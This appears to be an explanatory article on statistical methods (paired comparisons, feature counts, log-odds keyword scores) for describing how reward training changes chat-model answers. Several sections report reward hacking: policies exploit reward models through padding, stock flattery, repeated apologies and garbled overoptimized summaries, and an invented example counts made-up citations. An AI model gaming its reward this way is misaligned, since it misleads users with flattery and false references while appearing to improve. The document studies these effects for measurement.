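# Clustering and word statistics as baselines for describing how reward training changes a model's outputs

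## What is compared: answers from a model before and after reward training

Reward training is a late stage in making a chat model. Developers adjust the model so that its answers earn higher scores from a second model, the reward model, which they have trained to imitate people's judgements of which answers are better. This changes the answers, which may grow longer, break into bullet points or pick up a stock opening line. Training produces new weights and a higher score but no description of these changes, so researchers collect answers from before and after training and compare them. They can use counts, word statistics and the grouping of similar answers, which need little compute. They can also use a describer, a more compute-intensive method in which a separate language model reads both sets and states the difference in words.

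A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. One prompt can therefore yield many different answers, and the model defines a probability distribution over them. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores), and write π(y | x) for the probability of answer y given prompt x.

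*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual way to train a chat model. The model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text (pretraining), then to imitate good answers that people have written (supervised fine-tuning). Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on their choices to give any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The standard assumption is that people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between two scores matters, so equal scores mean an even chance and a two-point lead means about 88%.

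Reward training then changes the policy so as to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The second term penalizes the new policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this movement. For each answer drawn from the new policy, it takes the logarithm of the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference, then averages over answers. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. The base policy is the model before this training, and the tuned policy is the model after it.

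### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A reward model is a stand-in for people, and an imperfect one. Push the score far enough and the answers get worse while the score goes on rising, which is overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to chart this carefully. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let one fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the people, and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the small ones, and watched what happened to the gold score. With d standing for the square root of the KL between the initial and the optimized policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

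$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where α and β depend on such things as the size of the small reward model. The curve climbs, reaches its top where log d = α/β − 1, and then falls. (They add that the formula probably fails very close to zero.)

The pattern has held with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL allowed in training. Allowing more KL than about log M adds no gain and risks overoptimization. Because this limit is logarithmic, ten times the data justifies only a little more KL. The pattern also appears when the score comes from a rubric, a written checklist against which a grader marks each answer. In a medical run reported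 in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training-side score climbed to 72%, while the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing policies against a reward model to varying degrees. Human raters liked the summaries better at first, then much less as the optimization got stronger. An appendix contains vivid examples of overoptimized text, sampled from a policy that had overfitted to a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends by asking to change "this dumbass shitty ass policy". Summaries of posts on quite different subjects still just about convey the gist, but they follow the same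 pattern: somebody "stubbornly postponees" something, a run of question marks follows, and the text ends with a plea.

Those samples come from an old experiment that was designed to go too far, but milder cases still occur. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies until the training run collapsed.

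A misspelling that recurs in summaries of unrelated posts is easy to detect with word statistics. It will top any list of words ranked by how much more often the tuned policy uses them, as log-odds ratios do. Most changes are harder to detect this way.

### What counts as a shift

Let f be any rule that turns an answer into a number, such as its length in words, or 1 if it opens with a compliment and 0 if it does not. Each policy has a distribution of f over prompts and random draws, and a shift in f is a difference between the distributions before and after reward training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that ordinary reward training, with no safeguard against padding, increased the mean answer length of Llama-2-7B from 148 tokens to 346, and that of two newer models by nearly the same factor.

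People usually report the mean, which can miss a great deal. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random whole number and computed the exact probability of each possible reply. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the pretrained version of one small model, gemma-3-4b, spread its probability fairly evenly. The instruction-tuned version, with the opening of its reply fixed, put all of its probability on 17. An even spread over that range averages 15.5, so the mean would have changed little while nearly all the variety disappeared.

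KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved, but not in which direction. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward and still have a large KL, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while increasing KL only slightly. Describing what the training did therefore requires named properties of the answers.

### Before what?

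The "before" model can be any of three kinds, which the literature mixes up. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has also learned to answer requests. An earlier checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, perhaps just before reward training began or halfway through. The terms add to the confusion because most papers use "base model" for the pretrained model, while the base policy of a reward-training run has usually been instruction-tuned already. For example, all the initial policies of Gao and colleagues had been through supervised fine-tuning, and the reference policy of Aouad and colleagues was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a released instruction-tuned model.

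The choice of "before" model affects which changes are attributed to reward training, because instruction tuning also changes a model's outputs. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the pretrained GPT-3.5 turbo with its instruction-tuned version and found that informational genres stayed roughly the same in style, while fiction moved further towards an extreme. Comparing the pretrained model with the final one attributes all such changes to reward training.

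Comparing checkpoints saved after each training stage can show which stage changed a model's outputs, while comparing only the first and last checkpoints cannot. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) studied why tuned models write less varied stories, and it compared the OLMo models stage by stage because their makers publish a copy after each one. Most of the drop in variety came with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

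A pretrained model is also a poor comparison because it may not answer the prompt. Given "What causes the tides?", it can continue with four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Chat models expect each prompt inside a chat template, a fixed wrapper of special markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and a pretrained model has never learned it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given prompts in that wrapper. Pretrained models also don't mark the end of their turn, so *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) had to give them their own prompt format and stopping rules. Without such rules, measured answer length mostly reflects the cap on output length.

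Researchers have several ways round this, none of them free:

- Reword the request as text to be continued. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) turned "In a sentence, describe…" into a sentence that starts "If I had to describe" and leaves the description to come.
- Supply the opening. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that pretrained models often wrote repetitive text or something other than a story, and gave every model the first 20 tokens of a human-written one.
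- Give both models the same worked examples, so that only the weights vary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) did this, and the tuned model, now outside its usual wrapper, scored differently than it had inside it.
- Run the models with and without the template, as *As a Language Model* (2026) does, and see how much of the difference goes with the format.

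Prompt format can change a model's outputs even when its weights stay the same. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave the same instruction-tuned models plain text to continue and prompts in the chat template, and the template typically lowered variety further. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* did not control for prompt format. The word "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of the pretrained model's answers to introspective questions and in 34% of the tuned model's, but the pretrained model received plain prompts and the tuned model received chat prompts. The paper acknowledges that its comparison does not separate the effect of tuning from the effect of prompt format.

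To study the effect of a reward model, an analyst should start from the checkpoint saved just before reward training. If the developer has published only the pretrained and final models, the analyst can still compare them, taking care over format, but the differences will reflect all the training in between.

### The paired design

With the two policies chosen, the rest is a matter of letting nothing else vary. In a paired design both policies answer the same prompts, and the comparison runs prompt by prompt. If prompt i gets k answers from each policy, the analyst averages f over them and takes the difference, and the estimated shift is the mean of these differences over all n prompts:

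$$\hat{\Delta}_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar f_i^{\text{ tuned}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ base}}\right).$$

Pairing removes a large nuisance. A request for an essay gets a long answer from any policy and a request for a capital city gets a short one, and this variation cancels when each prompt serves as its own yardstick. What remains is noise of two kinds, and the variance of the estimate is

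$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{base}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{tuned}}^2}{k}\right).$$

Here σ²_prompt is how much the true shift varies from prompt to prompt, and the other two terms come from randomness in sampling the answers. More answers per prompt reduce only those two terms. For a fixed total number of answers, many prompts answered once therefore give a more precise estimate of the average shift than a few prompts answered many times. Several answers per prompt are worthwhile when the question is about particular prompts, such as whether the flattery appears only when people share their own poems, or when somebody wants to compare a policy with itself to see how large a difference chance alone can produce. Peeperkorn and colleagues needed to measure variety within a prompt, so they used 50 stories for each of 53 prompts.

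Both policies must use the same chat template and the same sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are. A temperature of zero always picks the most likely token, so it hides the distributions being compared. Ansari and Aouad et al. both use a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, as their reference setting.

The length cap is easier to get wrong. Peeperkorn and colleagues stopped each story at 500 tokens and *Narrowing the Horizon* stopped at 100, which is harmless when the task is a one-sentence description. But an answer of 420 English words is about 560 tokens, so a cap of 500 would cut off a tuned policy that writes at that length and leave a terser base policy alone. This would shrink the measured shift and remove closing phrases from only the tuned policy's answers. The cap should be well above the longer policy's usual length, and the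 write-up should include the share of answers that hit it.

Word differences found on one set of prompts should be tested on a second set, because checking ten thousand words will turn up some differences by chance. Neither set should include prompts used in the reward training, because a model can behave differently on prompts it was trained on. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the damage was largest on questions from outside the training data.

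Even a clean paired comparison describes only one pair of checkpoints. Ansari compared 15 pairs and found the same direction of change in all of them, but warns that a significance test on that count overstates the evidence because models from one vendor share much of their training. Results from a single run with a single reward model call for at least as much caution.

### Baselines, and an invented example

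A baseline is a simple method that a more complex one should outperform. Stiennon and colleagues found that human raters preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the dataset's reference summaries, so a summarizer that beat the references might still have lost to a rule that copies three sentences. Counts and word statistics are the equivalent baselines for describers. If a tally of opening phrases already shows that the tuned policy flatters people, a describer that reads thousands of answers and reports flattery adds nothing on that point. It is worth the extra compute only if it finds something the tally missed.

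An invented example with known numbers illustrates the methods. A developer trains a base policy against a reward model, then gives the same 1,000 prompts to the base and trained policies and collects one answer per prompt from each.

| Property of the answers | Base policy | Tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 180 | 420 |
| Answers that open with a compliment | 30 | 410 |
| Mean number of bullets per answer | 1.5 | 3.5 |
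| Answers with a made-up citation | 10 | 60 |

Answers become 2.3 times as long, about the increase Beigi and colleagues measured in real models. Complimentary openers go from 3% of answers to 41%, which anybody would notice after reading a page or two. Made-up citations go from 1% to 6%. A program can count words, bullets and opening phrases from the text alone, but a made-up citation looks just like a real one, so the table has figures for them only because somebody in the story looked up every reference.

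## Counting features chosen in advance: length, openers, lists and emoji

Counting words, bullets and opening phrases is a form of stylometry, the measurement of style, which is much older than chat models. It grew out of disputes about authorship. Writers differ in how often they use small words such as "of" and "upon", and they choose them without thinking, so the rates make a good fingerprint. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows built a measure on this idea and called it Delta. Take the n most common words in a collection of texts, often a hundred or more. If f_i(A) is the share of word i among all the words of text A, and σ_i is the standard deviation of that share across the collection, then

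$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|f_i(A)-f_i(B)\right|}{\sigma_i}.$$

The candidate whose known writings give the smallest Delta is the most likely author. Dividing by σ_i keeps the most common words from dominating the score.

Delta gives a distance but, like KL, doesn't show what the difference consists of. The linguist Douglas Biber studied what the differences are between kinds of text, rather than between authors. In 1988 he counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in speech and writing, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, and looked for groups of features that rise and fall together. He found six interpretable dimensions, one of which runs from narrative to non-narrative. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* places models on these dimensions. Before looking at any model, the researchers split each human text in two and measured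 how far the halves differed. On the dimension that runs from chatty, involved prose to informational prose, the second halves scored 1.5 points lower on average. A null split, which compares two random halves of one policy's answers, provides the same kind of check for reward training.

### What to count, and the hard cases

Chat models write their formatting in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat window turns into headings, bold type and lists. Counting most of these features therefore means counting punctuation marks in particular places.

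| Feature | Counting rule |
|---|---|
| Length | Unbroken runs of letters, allowing an apostrophe inside, so that "don't" is one word |
| Bullets | Lines that start with a hyphen, asterisk or plus sign and then a space |
| Bold | Stretches of text between two pairs of asterisks |
| Headings | Lines that start with one to six hash signs and then a space |
| Tables | A row of cells divided by upright bars (pipes), with a row of hyphens directly below it |
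| Emoji | Symbols as a reader sees them, however many characters the computer stores |
| Exclamation marks | Each mark outside code, with a run such as "!!!" counted once |
| Opening | The first five words, in lower case and without formatting |

Each of these rules miscounts some cases. The bullet rule counts a sign-off such as "- Anna" as a bullet, along with a row of spaced hyphens meant as a dividing line. Requiring at least two consecutive items removes most of these errors. The rule also misses lists that use the "•" character, which Markdown does not recognize as a bullet.

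Code causes more counting errors than prose. Programmers use the pipe to pass the output of one command to the next, as in `cat log.txt | sort`, so a program that counts every line containing a pipe as part of a table will miscount answers about the command line. Mathematicians also use the pipe for absolute values. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) publish the search patterns they used to count formatting in answers from 116 models. The patterns are good, but on raw text the heading pattern also matches a Python comment such as `# load the data`, and the bold pattern matches the middle of `2**3 + x**2`. If reward training makes a policy answer more questions with code, these errors increase and look like a change in style.

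The usual remedy is to remove code first, or to use a Markdown parser, a program that interprets the notation as a chat window would. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did both for answers from 18 models, and also searched for bullet characters that the parser misses. They counted only the words in prose, excluding tables and code, and reported most densities per 100 of those words.

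Counting emoji takes care because one emoji can consist of several code points, the numbered units that Unicode, the standard for digital text, uses to represent characters. The woman astronaut emoji combines a woman, an invisible joiner and a rocket, and a thumbs-up with a skin tone is two code points. If a model switches from plain thumbs-up emoji to skin-toned ones, the code point count doubles even though the number of emoji stays the same. Digits can also inflate the count. Unicode gives 0 to 9 its "emoji" property because they can form keypad symbols, so a program that counts every character with that property will count the digits in dates as emoji.

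For openers, the analyst counts how often each five-word opening occurs, reads the most common ones, and lists the phrases that count as compliments, such as "Great question". A rule that matches any answer starting with "great" also matches one starting with "Great Britain", while most lists miss "What a thoughtful thing to ask". Qiu and colleagues instead had a language model label whether each answer began with a pleasantry. This method can handle new wordings, but their definition of a pleasantry included both "Sure!" and praise for the question, so the label cannot separate politeness from flattery. Labeling with a model also takes more compute, and the label is no longer strictly a surface feature.

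Counting by hand does not guarantee accuracy. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a rater judged 80 machine-rewritten abstracts on 14 points, such as whether the rewrite used more hyphens than the original, and a program counted the same things. The rater and the program agreed on all 80 abstracts for seven of the points, but on only 68 for the point with the least agreement. The disagreements were concentrated in features with many instances to count.

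### Testing the difference

In the invented example, each of the 1,000 prompts has two answers. Each answer either opens with a compliment or doesn't, so each prompt falls into one of four cells. Suppose both answers open with a compliment on 18 prompts.

| | Tuned answer opens with a compliment | Tuned answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Base answer opens with a compliment** | 18 | 12 |
| **Base answer does not** | 392 | 578 |

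The 596 prompts on which the policies agree carry no information about the direction of change. If training had made no difference, each of the other 404 would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, compares the actual split with those tosses:

$$z = \frac{392-12}{\sqrt{392+12}} \approx 18.9.$$

Chance alone rarely produces a z-score beyond 2. When the policies disagree on a couple of dozen prompts or fewer, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. For instance, eight fair tosses split at least as unevenly as seven to one 7% of the time, so such a split is weaker evidence than it looks.

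The z-score grows with the number of prompts, so it is a poor measure of how much changed. With 100 prompts in the same proportions, it would be about 6, but the shift would still be 38 percentage points. The shift is the better number to report, and here it has a standard error of 1.6 points and a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 41. Pairing barely reduces the standard error, which is 1.65 if the pairs are ignored, because the base policy gives so few compliments that there is little prompt-to-prompt variation to cancel. Pairing usually helps much more with length, which depends heavily on the prompt.

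Counts such as words or bullets need a different test from yes-or-no features. One option is the mean of the prompt-by-prompt differences with its standard error. Another is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, so a few very long answers have less influence on the result. Testing thirty features also requires a stricter threshold than the usual 5%, since one or two would be expected to pass by chance even if training had changed none of them.

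### Length gets into everything

Bullets per answer rose from 1.5 to 3.5 in the example, but only in proportion to answer length, which grew from 180 words to 420. Per 100 words, the base policy writes 1.5/1.8 ≈ 0.83 bullets and the tuned policy 3.5/4.2 ≈ 0.83. The rise in bullets per answer could well be highly significant in a test on the paired differences, even though the tuned policy uses no more bullets for a given length.

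Length confounds nearly every count, so the usual advice is to report rates per 100 or 1,000 words. This works for features that can recur throughout an answer, but not for openers, because an answer has only one. In the example, complimentary openers rise from 0.17 to 0.98 per 1,000 words, about sixfold, while the share of answers that have one rises almost fourteenfold. The rate understates the change readers would notice because the answers also got longer. A rate per word is also a poor guide to how a page looks to readers, who see the total number of bullets.

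Averaging each answer's bullet rate can give a very different result from dividing all the bullets by all the words. If one answer has four bullets in 20 words and another has four in 400, the first method gives 10.5 bullets per 100 words and the second gives 1.9. Prompts that invite very short answers can dominate the first method's result. The 0.83 above was calculated with the second method.

Some ratios fall as texts get longer even when nothing else about the writing changes. The standard example is the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number, which falls because words start to repeat. Zilinskas and colleagues used both this ratio and a moving average of it over 50-word windows, which barely depends on length, for 127,092 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people choose between two anonymous answers. In one statistical model with all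 their measures, a higher moving average was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, while a higher plain ratio was associated with 26.3% lower odds. They advise against using the plain ratio as a measure of variety.

Formatting features also tend to occur together. When Zilinskas and colleagues fitted headings alone, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 22% higher odds of winning. With bold, lists, emoji and code in the same model, the figure was 9%. The association for lists shrank from 17% to 7%, and it was no longer significant once length and language were included. These results come from people's votes and don't show how a reward model scores formatting, but the same caution applies to before-and-after counts. If words, bullets, bold and headings all increase after training, the four increases may reflect a single change.

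### Comparing answers of the same length

Comparing only answers of about equal length is a stricter way to control for length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Long Way to Go* to measure how much of the gain from reward training came from length. They trained Llama-7B models against reward models built on three sets of preferences: answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). Mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide, calculated the rise in reward-model score within each bucket, and averaged these rises, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it. This average is the part of the gain that length does not explain.

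On WebGPT it was 2%. On RLCD it was 27% and on Stack 53%, where, they suggest, the answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow. They went on to train policies with no reward model at all, on the formula

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when an answer has the target length L. A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, preferred these policies to the base policy 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the real reward models scored 58%, 58% and 63%.

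Reward training can change more than the length of answers, even when length is the only reward. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the base policy and kept the longest. On WebGPT those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They attribute the difference to the KL penalty, which discourages padding with repetitive text. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%. The models are small and old by now, and the simulated judges may favour longer answers, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current reward models, but the method can still be used on them.

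Length matching can mislead because training changes which answers can be matched. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after standard training barely overlapped, so few buckets held answers from both policies. Singhal and colleagues therefore added runs with a stronger KL penalty, which on WebGPT kept answers to 120 tokens, and there 15% of the gain came from something other than length. In the invented example, a 300-word answer from the base policy is probably a reply to a request for an essay, while one from the tuned policy may be a reply to a simple question, so matching them compares answers to different kinds of prompts. Pairing answers of similar length to the *same* prompt avoids this, but it requires sampling many answers and discarding prompts where the two policies' lengths don't overlap.

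Matching answers by length is the wrong tool for describing what people will see when the model is released, because they will get the long answers. Zilinskas and colleagues also warn that a longer answer may be more complete, so removing length can remove quality.

### What the counts have found

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) set the length in the prompt. They took 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and cut two consecutive pieces of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first piece, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second piece on 66 of Biber's features. They dropped texts that any model had refused or failed to continue properly, which left 8,290. They tested each feature with the paired Wilcoxon test and adjusted for the number of tests.

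GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances…") at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nouns made from verbs and adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often as people did, and passives that name no agent about half as often. The pretrained Llama 3 models stayed close to the human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions moved away in much the same direction as GPT-4o. A simple linear classifier using these features distinguished the instruction-tuned models from people well over 90% of the time, and the pretrained ones about 75% of the time. Model size hardly mattered. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) similarly reports that pretrained models generally imitated the style of a text better than instruction-tuned ones did on the stylistic benchmark described above.

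This is good evidence that something after pretraining changes grammar as well as formatting, but not that reward training does. Reinhart and colleagues say they cannot find the cause because public documentation is lacking. Qiu and colleagues got closer by comparing successive checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Many of the habits that distinguish the two families, such as headings and stock openings and closings, were already pronounced after supervised fine-tuning. In later stages, the families grew further apart in headings and openers but closer in how densely they used lists. A comparison that starts from the base policy will therefore often show that training strengthened or weakened an existing habit.

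Describing newer models requires counting different features. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that readers are known to find difficult in chats, coding sessions and essays by 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. These included stacks of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one (a pattern "bites"). All nine of the recent large models used more of these inanimate subjects and more rare word sequences than people did.

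To compare texts with the same content, Clark and colleagues also machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, then counted again. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, English offered an alternative to it. Machine translation removes some of the style from anyone's prose, so the human comparison is still needed. Within the Olmo family, the excess grew from the pretrained model to the instruction-tuned model, and again to the version trained to reason.

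Their explanation also involves length, but here the pressure is toward shorter outputs. They fine-tuned a model under a penalty for long outputs, and it learned to use fewer tokens by choosing the shorter of two equivalent constructions, even where people would not. It also came to prefer the shorter form in constructions that were not part of the training. A reward that depends only on length can therefore change grammar, and an analyst who adjusts for length may remove the cause of the remaining differences from the analysis.

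### Do openers, lists and emoji still mark recent models?

Formatting distinguishes some models from others. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics and counted headings, bullets, numbered lists and bold text. GPT-4.1 used 6.3 of these per 1,000 words, and GPT-5.4 used none. Em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of machine writing, fell from 10.6 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1 to 1.4 in GPT-5.4. The samples are small, with ten essays per model and fewer for one, and the human essays he measured ranged from 0.3 to 17 em dashes per 1,000 words. Tuning doesn't always add formatting. A pretrained Llama model produced 28 of the counted formatting features in ten essays, and its instruction-tuned version produced five.

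Stock openers have become a better clue to which model wrote an answer, but a worse clue that a model wrote it at all. In the data of Qiu and colleagues, two answers to the same prompt differ in whether they have a stock opener only 7% of the time when they come from the same model, and 32% of the time when they come from different models. The gap between models widened by 85% from 2024 to 2026. Models have, however, become about 40% more alike in their use of lists. A 2026 study by Mansfield and colleagues, described in Reinhart's annotated reading list *llm style*, found that GPT-4o used more language of approval and admiration than human writers did, while GPT-5's emotional range was flat.

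Heavy formatting is still found elsewhere. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the Compar:IA ranking for formatting, Mistral Large 2512 dropped from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 climbed from 45th to 27th. Emoji are harder to judge. They were still associated with slightly higher odds of winning a vote in that July 2026 data, so they are still in use, but Qiu and colleagues did not include them in their 25 measures, and there is no comparable trend to cite.

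Even the newer markers go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5, its predecessor, in 19 of 21 comparisons by Clark and colleagues. The study of rewritten abstracts found some word and punctuation habits in only one of the two model versions it tested, though both versions reduced their use of "show" at about the same rate. A list of features drawn up for last year's model can therefore miss large changes in a policy. It still makes sense to run the counts on every new checkpoint, since they take almost no compute and a large shift in length or openers is worth knowing about at once, but finding no shift is much weaker evidence about the policy than finding a large one.

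Analysts can count only the features they have thought of. Reinhart's list also describes a study by Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who generated 20,000 stories with four recent models. Nearly 90% contained one of a small set of recurring elements: characters called Elias, Mara or Elara, settings such as lighthouses, or jobs such as clockmaker. Nobody would think to put lighthouses on a checklist beforehand, but anyone who had read fifty of the stories would notice them and could then test the pattern on fresh prompts. Made-up citations are even harder to catch by counting, because a count of references would probably show that the tuned policy gives more of them, which looks like an improvement even if the references are fake.

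## Finding the words that changed: log-odds ratios with a prior

The alternative to a checklist is to score every word in both sets of answers and read the list from the highest score down. Recurring names such as Elias or Mara would turn up even if nobody had suspected them. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, call this keyword analysis.

Many analysts score words with a method from political science. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion in 1999 and 2000. They compared speeches on one topic at a time, which keeps differences in subject out of the word lists. The paired design does the same for reward training.

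### Why the obvious scores fail

The crudest score is a word's raw count in one set of texts minus its raw count in the other. In the Senate data, this score marked "the", "of" and "and" as Republican words only because Republicans had said more on the subject. In the invented example, the tuned policy writes 420,000 words and the base policy 180,000, so almost every word appears to have increased.

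Dividing each count by the size of its corpus corrects for corpus size, but the top Democratic word then becomes "to" and the top Republican word "the", because common words show the largest differences in share by chance alone. If "the" makes up 5% of a text, a random change of one-fiftieth in its frequency moves its share by 1,000 words per million. A rare word would have to go from zero to 1,000 uses per million to score as high.

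Many analysts delete function words such as "the" and "her" from the comparison. Monroe and colleagues point out that it is hard to state the Democratic position on abortion without "her", and that "Senate" still ranks high on the Democratic list after the deletion, merely because senators say it often. Function words may also be what reward training changed, for example if the policy now writes "I" and "you" more often.

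Ratios have the opposite problem. The odds of a word are its share of the text divided by the share of everything else. The Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times the Democrats', which is informative, but their odds of using "April" were even higher, at 7.4 times. Words that only one party used have infinite ratios. Adding half a count to each zero makes the ratios finite, but the lists still start with oddities such as the stems of "bankruptcy" and "Chinese".

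A minimum count doesn't solve this either, because the most extreme words are then the ones just above the minimum. Monroe and colleagues suspect this happened in Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner's list of the baby names that best signal educated parents, which starts with Lucienne for girls and Dov for boys. A name needed at least ten uses to qualify, and the top names probably had only a few more.

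### Dividing by the uncertainty

Both failures come from ignoring how much a score varies by chance. Monroe and colleagues therefore estimate that variation for each word and divide by it. Let y₁ be the number of times a word occurs in the tuned policy's answers and n₁ the total number of words in them, with y₂ and n₂ for the base policy. Let a be a small pseudo-count for the word and a₀ the sum of the pseudo-counts of all words in the vocabulary. The smoothed log-odds of the word in corpus i are

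$$\ell_i = \log\frac{y_i + a}{n_i + a_0 - y_i - a},$$

and the log-odds ratio is the difference δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₂. A δ of zero means equal odds, and each 0.69 is a doubling. Kessler, in *Classy words*, a notebook of worked code, warns of a common programming error here, which is to add the pseudo-count on top and forget the other words' pseudo-counts underneath.

The uncertainty follows from treating each use of a rare word as an independent chance event. The variance of such a count is roughly the count itself. A small change in y changes log y by that amount divided by y, so the variance of log y is about y/y² = 1/y. The two corpora are separate samples, so their variances add:

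$$\sigma^2(\delta) \approx \frac{1}{y_1 + a} + \frac{1}{y_2 + a}, \qquad z = \frac{\delta}{\sigma(\delta)}.$$

The full formula has two more terms, for the counts of all the other words, but they are tiny in any corpus of more than about a thousand words. The smaller count largely determines the sum, so a word with 5,000 uses in one corpus and four in the other has about as uncertain a ratio as a word with 50 and four.

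*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) ranks words by a smoothed log ratio between machine and human text, without accounting for variance. In its English list, "conservationist" occurs 31 times in the machine text and never in the human text, while "captivated" occurs 94 times in the machine text and once in the human text. Adding 0.5 to each count makes both ratios exactly 63, so both words score 4.14. If the two corpora are equal in size, as the published scores imply, the z-scores are 2.9 for "conservationist" and 5.0 for "captivated", which occurs three times as often.

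On the Senate data, the z-score picked out words familiar from the debate. Republicans spoke more about the baby and the details of the procedure, and Democrats about the woman and her right to choose. But "the", "of" and "be" still ranked too high on the Republican list, so Monroe and colleagues used the prior to correct this.

### What the prior does

The Dirichlet prior is a probability distribution over word frequencies that the analyst assumes before seeing the data. It enters the formulas as pseudo-counts. The simplest version is flat, with the same small pseudo-count for every word, and Monroe and colleagues give 0.01 as an example.

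A flat prior keeps the arithmetic finite, but it can give a low score to a word that never occurs in one of the two texts. In the 34-language data, "additionally" occurs 421 times in the machine text and never in the human text. With a pseudo-count of 0.5 its z-score is 4.8, lower than the score for "captivated", which has 94 uses. With a pseudo-count of 0.01 its z-score is 1.1, too low to pass any usual cut-off. The score drops because the variance includes the term 1/(y₂ + a), which is 1/0.01 = 100 when y₂ is zero. The variance formula holds only when counts are much larger than pseudo-counts, so it fails for a count of zero. This is a serious fault for studying reward training, because the analyst wants to find phrases that the base policy never used and the tuned policy uses constantly.

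An informative prior gives each word a pseudo-count in proportion to its share of some background text, so that "the" gets a large one and "additionally" a small one. Analysts have chosen the background in different ways:

- Monroe and colleagues used Senate speeches on all topics.
- *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which compared machine feedback on the same essays under different descriptions of the student, pooled the two corpora it was comparing.
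- *Artificial Impressions* (2025) used 10,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

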